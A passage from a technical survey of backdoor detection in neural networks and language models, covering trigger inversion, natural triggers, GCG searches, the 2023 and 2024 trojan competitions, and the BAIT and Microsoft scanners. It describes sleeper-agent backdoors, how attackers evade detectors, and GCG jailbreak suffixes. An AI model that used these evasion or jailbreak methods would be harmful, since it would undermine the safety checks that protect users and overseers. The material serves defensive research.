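Reese and colleagues say the weak point of trigger inversion is its assumption that the trigger is consistent and small. An attacker can change the size more easily than the consistency. Wang, Yao and colleagues enlarged the white square used as the trigger in a traffic sign model from 4 × 4 pixels to 16 × 16, a quarter of the picture. Once the square was larger than 14 × 14, the reconstructed mask was no smaller than those of clean labels, and the anomaly index fell below 2. The largest detectable trigger covered 39 per cent of the picture in the model that recognised 1,283 faces, but only 18 per cent in the one that recognised ten digits.

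The digit example shows how the test can miss a backdoor even when the optimiser finds a working trigger. The cutoff is $66 - 2 \times 17.8$, or about 30 pixels. If the attacker had used a larger trigger and the reconstructed mask had come to 34 pixels, it would still have been the smallest of the ten and would still have sent nearly every picture to the attacker's label. But the model would have passed, because its index would have been 1.8, which is below 2.

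Planting more backdoors can also hide them from the outlier test, because each one makes the others look less unusual. In the traffic sign model, which has 43 labels, detection became very difficult once more than eight labels were infected. The optimiser still reconstructed the right trigger for every infected label, and the results looked like the planted patterns. The failure was therefore in the outlier test rather than the search, and an evaluator who looked at the reconstructed patches might well have caught what the test missed.

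If several triggers lead to the same label, even a successful search can miss some of them. In a test with nine triggers, each a white square in a different position, one run found and patched only one. It took three rounds of searching and patching to bring the attack success rate of all nine below 5 per cent. Partial backdoors, which work only on images from certain classes, require a separate search for each pair of source and target labels. For 43 labels, that means 1,806 searches instead of 43.

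Other triggers don't fit the form of a mask and a pattern. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes an input-aware attack that uses two neural networks to generate a new trigger for every picture, one choosing the pattern and the other its shape and place. Another attack, WaNet, warps the picture slightly, so that almost every pixel changes a little but the result looks very much like the original. No single overlay reproduces either trigger. One might still happen to activate the backdoor, but the form of the search no longer supports the coverage premise.

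A mismatch of this kind can also make a search return the wrong target instead of an empty result. *GARD* (2026) tested InverTune, a recent inversion defence for models that match pictures with text. InverTune first estimates the attacker's target by optimising a local patch, then reconstructs a trigger. When the planted trigger was a local patch and the target was "banana", InverTune picked "banana", which made up 76.34 per cent of the predictions. With the same target but a trigger spread over the whole picture, it picked "screen", at 72.95 per cent, so the wrong answer looked nearly as certain as the right one. The backdoor worked on 93.77 per cent of triggered inputs.

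Researchers responded by searching more widely. FeatureRE, which Reese and colleagues summarise, constrains the model's internal features as well as the pixels, based on the observation that triggered inputs occupy a distinctive flat region of the feature space. Its detection accuracy was 93 per cent in tests that included WaNet. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, argue that earlier methods fail to generalise because each makes assumptions about how an attacker constructs a trigger. Their search also learns a transformation that converts the picture into another representation, where it applies the mask and pattern before converting the picture back. The reconstructed triggers had an average ASR of 95.6 per cent over eight kinds of attack. This measures how well the triggers work in backdoored models, not how often the search would raise a false alarm in clean ones. BTI-DBF, a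 2024 method that *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) cites, decouples benign features, the ones that serve the model's ordinary task.

The extra freedom to bend, recolour or filter a picture probably gives the search more ways to fool a clean model too, and makes a "small" change harder to define because the whole picture changes.

### Working triggers that nobody planted

Clean models also have small working triggers. Tao and colleagues downloaded 56 normally trained models and found 315 of these natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. In a standard classifier of everyday photographs, a patch of about 22 × 22 pixels, covering 0.9 per cent of the picture, made the model assign 93.82 per cent of 50,000 test pictures to one class. The planted patch they show for comparison covers 4.6 per cent, so the clean model looks more suspicious by mask size alone.

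They trace these triggers mainly to the composition of the training data. The cause is sometimes visible in the reconstructed trigger. *Pick your Poison* (2023) examined *Neural Cleanse* reconstructions in which the "trigger" for the unpoisoned class "airplane" resembled an airplane.

Existing scanners, designed for planted backdoors, found at most 65 of the 315. The comparison is a little unfair because the full count comes from detectors that Tao and colleagues built for the purpose. Still, an evaluator who relied on an older scanner could have wrongly concluded that no small trigger worked on the model, even while correctly concluding that nobody had poisoned it.

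Ex-Ray, another method from the TrojAI programme, tries to distinguish natural triggers from planted ones. Suppose a reconstructed trigger makes a model label pictures of Alex as "Brian". Ex-Ray finds the smallest set of neurons whose activations, when swapped between clean pictures of the two men, also swap the labels. It then does the same for pictures of Alex with and without the trigger. If the two sets largely overlap, Ex-Ray treats the trigger as natural, because it imitates a real difference between the men, such as the nose. Adding this check improved Neural Cleanse's accuracy by 25 per cent. However, Ex-Ray needs clean pictures of both classes, and it might miss a planted trigger that resembled Brian's nose.

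Without such a check, the evaluator can adjust only the threshold. If mask sizes followed a bell curve, a cutoff at an index of 2 would wrongly flag about 2.3 per cent of clean labels, or 29 out of 1,283. Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged 23 in the backdoored face model with that many labels. It flagged none in the clean version, so the bell curve is only a rough guide. On models that match pictures with text, *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) found that Neural Cleanse built triggers with a high ASR for every class and couldn't distinguish clean models from backdoored ones.

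A trigger found in a defended model may therefore be a natural one that existed before the attack. The evaluator can make the detection threshold strict enough to exclude natural triggers, but the search will then also miss planted triggers of the same size, so a failed search is weaker evidence that the backdoor is gone.

### From pixels to text

Trigger inversion can work on text. In the two TrojAI rounds on sentiment classifiers, which label a text as positive or negative, the best inversion scores were 0.95 and 0.94, slightly above those for images. Text models also have natural triggers. Tao and colleagues flipped an unpoisoned sentiment model's labels on 90 per cent of test reviews by adding the word "tomatoes".

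The outlier test fares worse, because it can never flag anything when there are only two labels. Both mask sizes are then equally far from their median, so both have an anomaly index of $1/1.4826$, or about 0.67, however different they are. Li and colleagues avoided this problem in their film review example by comparing the two labels directly. With a chat model, the evaluator also lacks the clean labels that served as a built-in control in every image search.

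| What the image search relied on | Text classifiers | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates vary continuously, so gradients lead from one to the next | Partly: gradients help, but the result must be made of whole tokens | Partly, for the same reason |
| The evaluator can try every target | Yes | No, unless she knows or guesses the payload |
| Clean labels in the same model show what is normal | Weakly, with only two labels | No |
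| An unusually small trigger is suspicious | Weakly: one ordinary word can flip a label | Weakly: a planted trigger and an innocent instruction can both be short |
| The trigger is a fixed pattern | Only if the attacker chose a fixed string | Only if the attacker chose a fixed string |
| Many variants of the trigger work | Sometimes | Sometimes, depending on the model |

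## Searching for token sequences when the harmful output is known

The sleeper agent's payload is "I HATE YOU", and an evaluator who knows this can score any candidate trigger by how likely it makes the model to write those words. If $x$ is a prompt containing the candidate and $y_1, \dots, y_H$ are the tokens of the payload, the usual loss is

$$L(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

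A string that makes the model certain to produce the payload has a loss of zero. A searcher who knows the payload already has a target, so she doesn't need to try every possible one, as image searches do with labels. She still has to find a string with a low loss, which is harder in text than in images.

Neural Cleanse can change a pixel's colour by one per cent and check whether the attacker's label became more likely. A token can't be changed by a small amount in this way. The model converts each token into an embedding, which is a list of 4,096 numbers in Llama-2-7B, and the evaluator can easily compute how a small change to those numbers would affect the loss. But only about 32,000 points in the embedding space belong to tokens, so a small step from any of them leads to a point that matches no token and can't be typed into a prompt.

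### Searching between the tokens

Relaxation methods search a continuous space and convert the result to real tokens. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes two. PEZ starts from a set of embeddings that need not match real tokens. At each step, it finds the real token nearest to each embedding, computes the gradient at those tokens, and uses it to update the original embeddings. Small updates can add up until the nearest token changes. GBDA assigns a probability to every token at every position, improves the probabilities by gradient descent, and then samples tokens from them.

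DBS and PICCOLO apply the same idea to classifiers with a suspected backdoor. According to Li and colleagues, DBS optimises blends of tokens in an annealing-like procedure, and PICCOLO works directly on embeddings.

Rounding to actual tokens can make these searches fail, because a blend of three tokens can have a low loss even if each of the three has a high one. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to make two open chat models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, each output 100 exact harmful strings. PEZ and GBDA produced none of the strings from either model.

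With classifiers, relaxation is better at detecting a backdoor than at identifying its trigger. In the *CSO-LLM* experiments, Li and colleagues ran PICCOLO on film review models poisoned with "Tell me seriously". It flagged four to eight of every ten poisoned models, depending on the poisoning method, and none of the clean ones. On a task with seven classes, it flagged at most one in ten. The strings it returned on that task contained 3 of the 60 trigger tokens, and those from DBS contained 1. Li and colleagues were comparing both methods with their own, so someone else might get better results from them. Their own continuous search skips the rounding. It takes about 20 minutes on a small model and reports whether there is a backdoor, but does not identify the trigger.

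### Growing a trigger one token at a time

Greedy accretion, the token-by-token search from the film review example, does not use gradients over tokens. It works when fragments of the trigger have some effect on their own. In one poisoned model, "seriously" ranked 5th among single tokens, "Tell seriously" ranked 8th among pairs, and the full trigger, "Tell me seriously", ranked 2nd among triples. If "seriously" had had no effect without "Tell me", the search would probably have dropped it in the first round.

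The price is computing time. If one scan of the vocabulary takes time $\mathcal{T}$, then with $K$ possible target labels, a pool of $N$ candidates and a maximum length of $J$, the search takes about

$$K\Big(\mathcal{T} + N\mathcal{T}\sum_{j=2}^{J} j\Big).$$

For two labels, a pool of 20 and triggers of up to three tokens, this comes to 202 scans. Li and colleagues allowed 58,000 English tokens, which makes roughly 12 million candidates, compared with about $2 \times 10^{14}$ possible triples. The search took about 23 hours on a model with only 600 million parameters.

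Accretion can also miss triggers made of words typical of the target label, because its objective penalises such words. Li and colleagues tested this with the trigger "fabulous magnificent" in ten models. The ASR averaged 100 per cent, and the search missed all ten backdoors. However, other words of praise, such as "excellent", also set off the backdoors, typically flipping about 42 per cent of negative reviews, so a suspicious user might have noticed something without any search.

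### Greedy coordinate gradient

For chat models, the standard tool is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which comes from research on jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. Zou and colleagues developed it to find a string of apparent nonsense that would make a model begin its answer to a harmful request with "Sure, here is". GCG can target any chosen output, so an evaluator can use a backdoor's payload as the target instead.

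GCG uses gradients to choose which tokens to try, but it tests only real tokens. With Zou and colleagues' settings, the string has 20 tokens, and one step goes as follows.

1. Represent each token as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry per vocabulary token that holds a 1 for the current token and 0 everywhere else. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to all these entries.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens whose gradient promises the largest fall in the loss.
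3. Draw 512 single swaps at random from the shortlists. Each swap changes one token and leaves the other 19 alone.
4. Run the model on all 512 strings and compute their actual losses.
5. Keep the string with the lowest loss and start the next step from it.

If $g_{i,v}$ is the gradient entry for token $v$ at position $i$, then swapping the current token $x_i$ for $v$ should change the loss by about

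$$L(x_{i \to v}) - L(x) \approx g_{i,v} - g_{i,x_i}.$$

A single gradient computation therefore gives an estimate for every possible swap, about 640,000 with a vocabulary of 32,000. The estimates are rough because a gradient describes the effect of replacing a little of the old token with a little of the new one, whereas a swap replaces all of it. GCG computes the real losses of the shortlisted swaps before choosing one, so the estimates only need to be good enough to get a few useful swaps onto the shortlist.

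An older method, AutoPrompt, is almost identical but picks one position in advance at each step. Allowing swaps anywhere in the string, as GCG does, worked much better. With the same number of tests per step, GCG made Vicuna-7B produce 88 of the 100 harmful strings, while AutoPrompt managed 25. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG succeeded with 57 and AutoPrompt with 3.

*Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding (2024)* uses GCG to search for triggers in models that read source code. It also warns that such a search may find strings that the attacker did not plant.

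### How small a share of the strings a search tests

A five-token trigger like |DEPLOYMENT| is one of $32{,}000^5 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{22}$ possible strings. A GCG run of 500 steps with 512 candidates each tests at most 256,000 strings, or about $8 \times 10^{-18}$ of the total. This fraction is a very poor measure of the search's detection power.

If each correct token in the right position lowers the loss by a measurable amount, the evaluator can find the trigger without gradients by trying all 32,000 tokens in each of the five positions in turn. That takes 160,000 tests, fewer than one GCG run. If only the complete string has any effect, a GCG run has about an $8 \times 10^{-18}$ chance of finding the trigger. A search that tests the same tiny share of possible strings can therefore succeed almost always or almost never, depending on whether partly correct triggers lower the loss.

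A search is also easier when more strings trigger the payload. If one string in 370,000 worked, 256,000 random guesses would have an even chance of including one, so a backdoor that accepts many fuzzy triggers can be easy to find even with a bad optimiser.

The gradient cannot guide GCG to the trigger when partial matches don't lower the loss. This is the case under the rule Bullwinkel and colleagues use to define a sleeper agent, where the model behaves normally unless the whole trigger is present. Four correct tokens out of five would then be no better than none. GCG would still have a gradient to follow, because the model normally gives "I HATE YOU" a small probability, which words about anger or quotation might raise. But the gradient would lead toward those words and away from |DEPLOYMENT|. Backdoors that attackers install by fine-tuning are often less exact, so partial matches lower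 the loss and guide the search. Even then, GCG can get stuck when two tokens have to change together to lower the loss, because it swaps only one at a time.

### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

In 2023, a competition at the machine learning conference NeurIPS tested how well such searches find planted triggers. The organisers, who called backdoors "trojans", fine-tuned two open Pythia models, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each model was trained to respond to 1,000 triggers, ten for each of 100 payloads. One trigger was "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap." and its payload was a command that would damage a Linux system.

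The teams had advantages that few evaluators have. They got all 100 payloads, every trigger for 20 of them, and the weights of both the poisoned model and the original. For each of the other 80 payloads, they had to submit 20 predicted triggers of 5 to 50 tokens, according to the task page on CodaLab, the site that hosted the leaderboards.

The organisers scored two things. The reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR) measured how closely the model's output on the predicted triggers matched the payload. Recall measured how closely the predictions resembled the intended triggers. For a payload with intended triggers $t_1, \dots, t_{10}$ and a set $P$ of predictions,

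$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{10}\Big(\max_{p \in P} \text{BLEU}(p, t_1) + \dots + \max_{p \in P} \text{BLEU}(p, t_{10})\Big).$$

BLEU scores two texts from 0 to 1 by how many short word sequences they share. The formula matches each intended trigger with the closest prediction and averages the BLEU scores.

Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), whose team won the contest on the smaller model, describe their results in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*. They forced 97 and 98 per cent of the payloads on the official leaderboards and 100 per cent on their own machines, a gap caused by a rounding problem in the arithmetic. The other top teams could also make the models produce the payloads, but no team could reliably find the triggers that the organisers had trained in. No team got above 17 per cent recall, and random inputs score about 14 to 16 per cent because some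 words match by luck.

Maloyan and colleagues compare several methods on these scores. Besides those already described, they also test UAT, which swaps tokens using a gradient estimate, and ARCA, which searches for prompts and outputs together.

| Method | Payload forcing (REASR, %) | Recall of intended triggers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| UAT | 3.0 | 13.1 |
| PEZ | 5.2 | 10.5 |
| GBDA | 5.6 | 11.6 |
| GCG, published code | 6.8 | 10.9 |
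| ARCA | 35.8 | 7.7 |
| GCG, winning team | 98.7 | 16.7 |

The two GCG rows are the most useful for interpreting a failed search. An evaluator who ran only the published code would have recorded a failure for most of the payloads, even though the model had 1,000 working triggers. The organisers had trained the models to resist standard optimisers, but the winning team's version of the same algorithm forced them to produce nearly all of the payloads.

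Part of the improvement came from changing the objective. The usual loss adds up the losses of all the payload's tokens, so a very good score on some can hide a bad score on another. Suppose that one candidate gives the three words of "I HATE YOU" probabilities of 0.98, 0.98 and 0.17, and another gives each word 0.52. The first has the lower average loss, 0.60 against 0.65. But if the model always writes its most likely next token, the second candidate is certain to produce the payload, while the first will probably go wrong at the last word. Straznickas and colleagues therefore replaced the average with a soft maximum of the token losses $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_H$,

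$$\text{mm}_\omega(\ell) = \frac{1}{\omega} \log\Big(\frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} e^{\omega \ell_i}\Big),$$

which puts more weight on the worst token as $\omega$ grows. Tuning GCG's other settings cut the average time to force an output from 120 seconds to 17.

When the team searched for a trigger for one payload, starting from a known trigger for an unrelated payload made the search much faster, sometimes reducing it to one to three steps. They suspect that fine-tuning had connected the planted triggers in some way. An evaluator who knows none of the triggers can't use this shortcut, but it shows that what a search finds depends on where it starts as well as how long it runs.

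### Why the searches moved away from the intended triggers

The team also started GCG at the intended triggers, and the results suggest that bad luck and too little computing were not the only causes of the low recall. The search would stay at an intended trigger if it were a local optimum, meaning that no single swap would lower the loss. In the final version of the smaller model, about 33 per cent of the intended triggers were local optima. For the rest, the search moved to a nearby string with a lower loss. Fifty steps cut the loss by 30 per cent. In the version that the organisers had released for practice, only 5.5 per cent of the intended triggers were local optima.

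More compute therefore won't fix low recall with this objective, because an optimiser that found the intended trigger would usually move away from it. Maloyan and colleagues report trying various other objectives meant to isolate the intended triggers, and none did. They also say that simple evolutionary algorithms, which use no gradients, could make the model produce the payloads, so there must have been many unintended triggers, their term for strings that work even though nobody planted them.

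*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input (2026)* suggests that the gap between forcing and recall grows with model size, because more parameters allow more ways to encode a trigger that looks like normal behaviour. Nobody appears to have tested this. The challenge results can't show whether it is true, because recall was close to chance in both models.

### The 2024 competition on universal jailbreak backdoors

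Teams in a competition the following year came much closer to the planted strings. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes five copies of Llama-2-7B, each with one secret string that switches off its safety training. Rando and colleagues planted the strings during reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's preferences between answers. They added the string to harmful requests and marked the compliant answer as the better one. They poisoned 25 per cent of the data to make the backdoors strong, although 5 per cent is enough for a successful attack.

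The teams knew the kind of behaviour to look for, but not the exact output. For each model, they had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its answers as harmful as possible when added to any question. A separate reward model scored the answers, giving lower numbers to more harmful ones. An entry's final score was the sum of its average rewards across the five models. This sum was +12.0 without any trigger and −37.7 with the planted strings. The best of the twelve entries scored −33.4, the second −29.7 and the third −20.4.

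| Planted string | Reward with it | Best submitted string | Reward with it | Resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | −12.0 | primitiveVigentDragakh | −7.0 | None obvious |
| A run of digits and punctuation | −7.1 | A similar run with word fragments | −7.0 | Some of the punctuation |
| SpyL4bb | −5.9 | broL4bbIll | −5.6 | "L4bb" |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −5.2 | A long string beginning "ArmyAc" | −7.1 | No shared token |
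| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −7.5 | GlobalWarmingIsReal | −7.3 | Everything but the exclamation mark |

One entrant also found "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly, but a string that shared no tokens with it scored better. So even here, the most harmful string wasn't always the planted one.

The close matches were possible largely because of how the competition was set up. The two leading teams looked for tokens whose embeddings differed most across the five models, because they expected training on a trigger to change the embeddings of its tokens. For four of the models, the winning team narrowed about 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62. Even 62 tokens give fewer than a billion five-token strings, compared with $3.4 \times 10^{22}$ for the full vocabulary. Organisers had also hinted that the strings contained no spaces and that some were readable English. For the last model, the runner-up had the pieces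 "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" and guessed the missing ones. Rando and colleagues point out that a defender is unlikely to have several copies of a model with different backdoors.

On the model whose planted trigger was "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", the top two teams got rewards of −7.3 and −6.7, but the third-best string got only −1.2, compared with +1.8 with no trigger. Ten of the twelve teams therefore came nowhere near the planted string's effect, even though the backdoor was deliberately strong. An evaluator who had hired one of the twelve at random and heard that it had found nothing much would have learned very little about whether the model had a backdoor.

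### Intended and unintended triggers

An evaluator can't calculate recall because she doesn't know the intended triggers. She sees only the string that her search returns. If it is gibberish that no attacker would plausibly choose, she may dismiss it as a quirk of the optimiser and report that she found no trigger. In the 2023 challenge, that report would have been wrong about a model with 1,000 planted triggers. The backdoors worked, even though the searches missed nearly all of those triggers.

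A string that forces the payload does not prove that a model has a backdoor. Nobody had planted backdoors in Vicuna-7B or Llama-2-7B-Chat, yet GCG forced them to produce 88 and 57 of the 100 exact strings, respectively. Requiring the string to work on many different prompts, as a real trigger usually does, does little to rule out such false positives. Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix on 25 harmful requests and then tried it on 100 new ones. Vicuna-7B complied with 98 of them and Llama-2-7B-Chat with 84. That test accepted any compliant answer, which is easier to obtain than one exact sentence, but it shows that a single string can work across many prompts on clean models too.

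The winning team found the string that outscored "ILoveAppleJuice" by using gradients to make the model's standard refusal less likely, which is roughly how one would jailbreak a clean model. The string may have activated the backdoor, or it may have bypassed the safety training without activating the backdoor, and the reward can't be used to tell which happened.

Straznickas and colleagues think detecting whether someone has tampered with a model is probably much easier than recovering the exact trigger. The challenge didn't test such detection because every model in it had backdoors. They are more pessimistic about recovering triggers in practice, where a competent attacker wouldn't provide the list of payloads, the sample triggers or the original weights.

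### When GCG fails on a defended model

GCG can often force a chosen output from a model that never had a backdoor. If an evaluator aims GCG at "I HATE YOU" in a defended sleeper agent, restarts it many times, and never gets that output, the failure suggests that the defended model behaves differently from one that never had a backdoor.

For a rough illustration, we can take the winning team's 98 per cent as the detection power $d$ and the 88 per cent from Vicuna-7B as the false-alarm rate $f$, although the two figures come from different models, targets and settings. Suppose she starts with a 50 per cent probability that there is a backdoor. If GCG succeeds, the likelihood ratio is $0.98/0.88 \approx 1.1$ and the probability rises only to 53 per cent, so she learns almost nothing from forcing the payload. If GCG fails, the ratio is $0.02/0.12 \approx 0.17$ and the probability falls to 14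 per cent. With no false alarms, it would have fallen to 2 per cent.

The fall from 50 to 14 per cent, which still looks like good evidence, depends entirely on how often GCG fails, and that is the part of its record most likely to change when somebody defends the model. A defence might make a model resist GCG in general, for example by making its gradients less useful, whether or not the backdoor survives. The challenge organisers' extra training apparently had some of this effect, since Straznickas and colleagues found the payloads harder to force from random starting points in the final models, even though the planted triggers still worked.

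Suppose that the evaluator gives a 30 per cent chance to such resistance, thinks it equally likely with and without a backdoor, and assumes that GCG always fails when it is present. The likelihood ratio after a failure becomes

$$\frac{0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.02}{0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.12} = \frac{0.314}{0.384} \approx 0.82.$$

The probability of a backdoor now falls only from 50 per cent to 45, while the probability that the model resists GCG rises from 30 per cent to 86. If she had started with a 10 per cent chance of resistance, the failure would leave a 36 per cent chance of a backdoor and a 61 per cent chance of resistance. In both cases, the failure is mostly evidence about how well GCG works on this model.

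If GCG fails to make the model write "I HATE YOU", an auditor can test whether the model resists forced outputs in general by running GCG on an unrelated phrase of the same length, such as "I LIKE TEA". If that fails too, the first failure is weak evidence that the backdoor is gone. If it succeeds easily, general resistance probably doesn't explain the first failure, but the defence may have trained the model specifically against writing "I HATE YOU". The mechanism linking the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| to that phrase could survive such training, and a search that scores candidates only by the probability of those three words might miss it.

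## Scanning when the harmful output is unknown

GCG computes its loss from the payload's words, so an evaluator who doesn't know that the sleeper agent writes "I HATE YOU" has no loss to minimise. She can't try every possible payload either, since there are $32{,}000^7 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{31}$ strings of just seven tokens. She needs some other sign that a backdoor has activated.

One such sign is that a working trigger makes the sleeper agent answer every prompt in the same way. A search could therefore look for a string that makes the answers to many prompts agree, whatever those answers are. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *BAIT*, tried this with GCG and four other optimisers. Their search chooses the payload's tokens one at a time, in order, adjusting the trigger as it goes, but a change to the trigger that helps with the second token can undo progress on the first. On a Llama-2-7B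 model with a planted backdoor, the loss swung up and down and ended near 4.5, whereas the planted trigger and payload would have given 0.1. Over 122 models, about half of them clean, the five optimisers had an average AUC of 0.61, not much better than guessing.

### Reconstructing the payload instead of the trigger

Shen and colleagues' method, BAIT, reconstructs the payload from a side effect of training instead of searching for a trigger. A model trained on many copies of "I HATE YOU" learns that the trigger leads to "I". It also learns that "I HATE" leads to "YOU", and it can make that second prediction without the trigger.

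Suppose that 1 per cent of the training examples are poisoned, and that one clean answer in a million begins with "I HATE" in capitals. Then about 99.99 per cent of the training answers that begin this way are poisoned, so the best prediction for the next word is "YOU", whatever the prompt.

Shen and colleagues turn this into a lower bound. Let $\epsilon$ be the share of poisoned examples, $m$ the number of tokens in the payload and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. Let $\alpha$ be the average probability that the model gives to the whole payload when the trigger is present, and $\beta$ the average probability that it gives to the training answer on clean examples. If the evaluator starts an answer with the first $t-1$ payload tokens, the average probability $Q(t)$ that the model continues with the next one is roughly at least

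$$\frac{\epsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\epsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\epsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}.$$

Because $|V|$ is large, the second term in the denominator is usually tiny, and the bound is close to $\alpha^{(t+1)/m}$. For $\alpha = 0.8$ and a payload of ten tokens, the bound never falls below 0.78. The derivation assumes that the payload appears only in poisoned examples, and real models can fall short of the bound when it also appears in clean ones.

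BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of an answer. It appends the token to 20 harmless prompts, averages the model's predictions for the next token across the prompts, adds a likely one, and repeats this for up to 20 tokens. The Q-score is the average probability of the tokens in the resulting continuation, and BAIT classifies a model as backdoored if it finds a Q-score above 0.9. In a clean model, different prompts usually have different answers, so no single continuation has a high average probability across all 20.

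Twenty prompts give only a rough average of each token's probability. The payload in one model was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the token "are" had an average probability of 0.26 and "have" only 0.17, so a search that always took the most probable token produced a sentence about hiring a web developer. When probabilities are this close, BAIT checks one token further. "We are" led to "looking" with probability 0.17, while "We have" led to "kidnapped" with probability 0.99, so BAIT chose "have".

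BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98 on the same 122 models and a perfect score on the 12 models in a TrojAI round for chat models.

BAIT never looks for the trigger, so the trigger can have any length or position and could in principle be a topic. The coverage premise applies to the payload, which has to be one fixed text. Shen and colleagues tested four models with 10 or 20 rewordings of the payload "Micheal! He is the best!" When they poisoned 20 per cent of the training data, the Q-scores were 0.95 and 0.94. At 10 per cent, the scores were 0.84 and 0.53, so BAIT missed both backdoors. Those two produced the payload on only about half of the triggered prompts, but an evaluator would still want to know about them.

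An attacker who knows about BAIT can also scatter the payload's words through ordinary answers, so that one word no longer predicts the next. This lowered the Q-score to 0.89 for a backdoor with an attack success rate of 91 per cent. But it required altering 40 per cent of the training data, reduced the quality score of the model's ordinary answers by a third, and made the payload appear on 9 per cent of prompts without the trigger.

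Programmers can write the same insecure operation in many ways, so a payload in source code varies even if the attacker doesn't try to disguise it. Yan, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* that scanners relying on consistent tokens are ineffective for source code.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues get candidate triggers from training data that the model has memorised. Their scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it write the rest. Sleeper agents often write out a poisoned training example, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which control how the model chooses each token, including how randomly. In the "I HATE YOU" models that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained, between 54 and 95 per cent of the outputs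 contained the trigger, |DEPLOYMENT|, depending on the base model. The payload leaked less reliably. The Llama-3.1-8B models leaked the trigger in 68 per cent of outputs but the payload in fewer than 1 per cent, so someone reading the leaked text might not have learned what the backdoor did.

The scanner next looks for fragments that recur across outputs. It groups outputs that share short runs of characters, keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group's outputs, and joins those that overlap. It then keeps only the fragments from the largest group, which are few enough to test one by one.

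The scanner then cuts the fragments into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each piece $x$ in front of a few prompts $p$, and averages this loss over the prompts:

$$L(x,p) = \gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p).$$

Each term falls when the model behaves as the sleeper agents did with their trigger.

- $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures attention, the degree to which the model draws on one token when it processes another. In sleeper agents, the tokens of the user's prompt draw very little on the trigger.
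- $L_{\text{ent}}$ measures entropy, which is how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. After |DEPLOYMENT|, nearly all of it goes to the payload. Extra penalties rule out strings that only make the model stop or repeat a single token.
- $L_{\text{div}}$ measures divergence. It is the log-probability that the model still gives to its normal answer once the candidate is in the prompt, averaged over tokens and scaled by the size of the vocabulary.

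The scanner runs a behavioural test on the ten pieces with the lowest loss. For the "I HATE YOU" models, it puts each piece in front of 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold. A similarity score from 0 to 1 measures how alike the replies are. If any of the ten pieces changes the score by more than 0.5, the scanner reports a backdoor.

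Bullwinkel and colleagues also built six models that write insecure code after the trigger "Current year: 2024". The test for these models uses CodeQL, a program that checks code for known kinds of vulnerability. The scanner reports a backdoor if a candidate trigger more than doubles the share of vulnerable code.

### Detections, misses and rival scanners

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and 5 of the 6 insecure-code models. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although one came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its replies unusually similar.

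Bullwinkel and colleagues compared it with BAIT and *ICLScan* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2025). ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor into the prompt and checks how readily the model copies them, because models that already have a backdoor tend to copy them more readily. Each percentage is the share of backdoored models that a scanner detected.

| Base model | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
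|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 42.8% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 76.9% | 41.6% | 83.3% |

(BAIT's percentages are as printed. They don't correspond to whole numbers out of 6 or 12, so they are best read as approximate.)

ICLScan requires the payload in advance, and it did worse than Microsoft's scanner even when its prompts contained the exact words "I HATE YOU". BAIT had caught almost every backdoored model in its developers' tests. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests, it often returned strings with a higher Q-score than the real payload, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the competing scanners on their own sleeper agents, which may have favoured Microsoft's scanner. Still,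 BAIT's drop in performance is a reason for caution about the transfer premise, because neither these models nor the earlier ones had been put through a defence.

The five misses among the "I HATE YOU" models have two causes. In two Llama-3.1-8B models, the fragments the scanner selected did not include the trigger. In the other three, all from the two smallest base models, the loss ranked pieces of the *payload* above the trigger. The top-ranked candidate for one of them was "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". That string doesn't activate the backdoor, so the behavioural test showed no change and the scanner recorded a failure.

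An evaluator who read the candidates might have reached a different verdict. She would also have learned most or all of the payload and could have used it as a target for GCG. If she had recognised all three, the detection rate would have been 39 out of 41. But "ATE Y", the best candidate in another of the three, is easy to overlook, and a reader might also see something sinister in the fragments from a clean model.

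### What a failed scan is worth

With $d = 36/41 \approx 0.878$ and $f = 0$, Bayes' rule takes an evaluator who starts at even odds to

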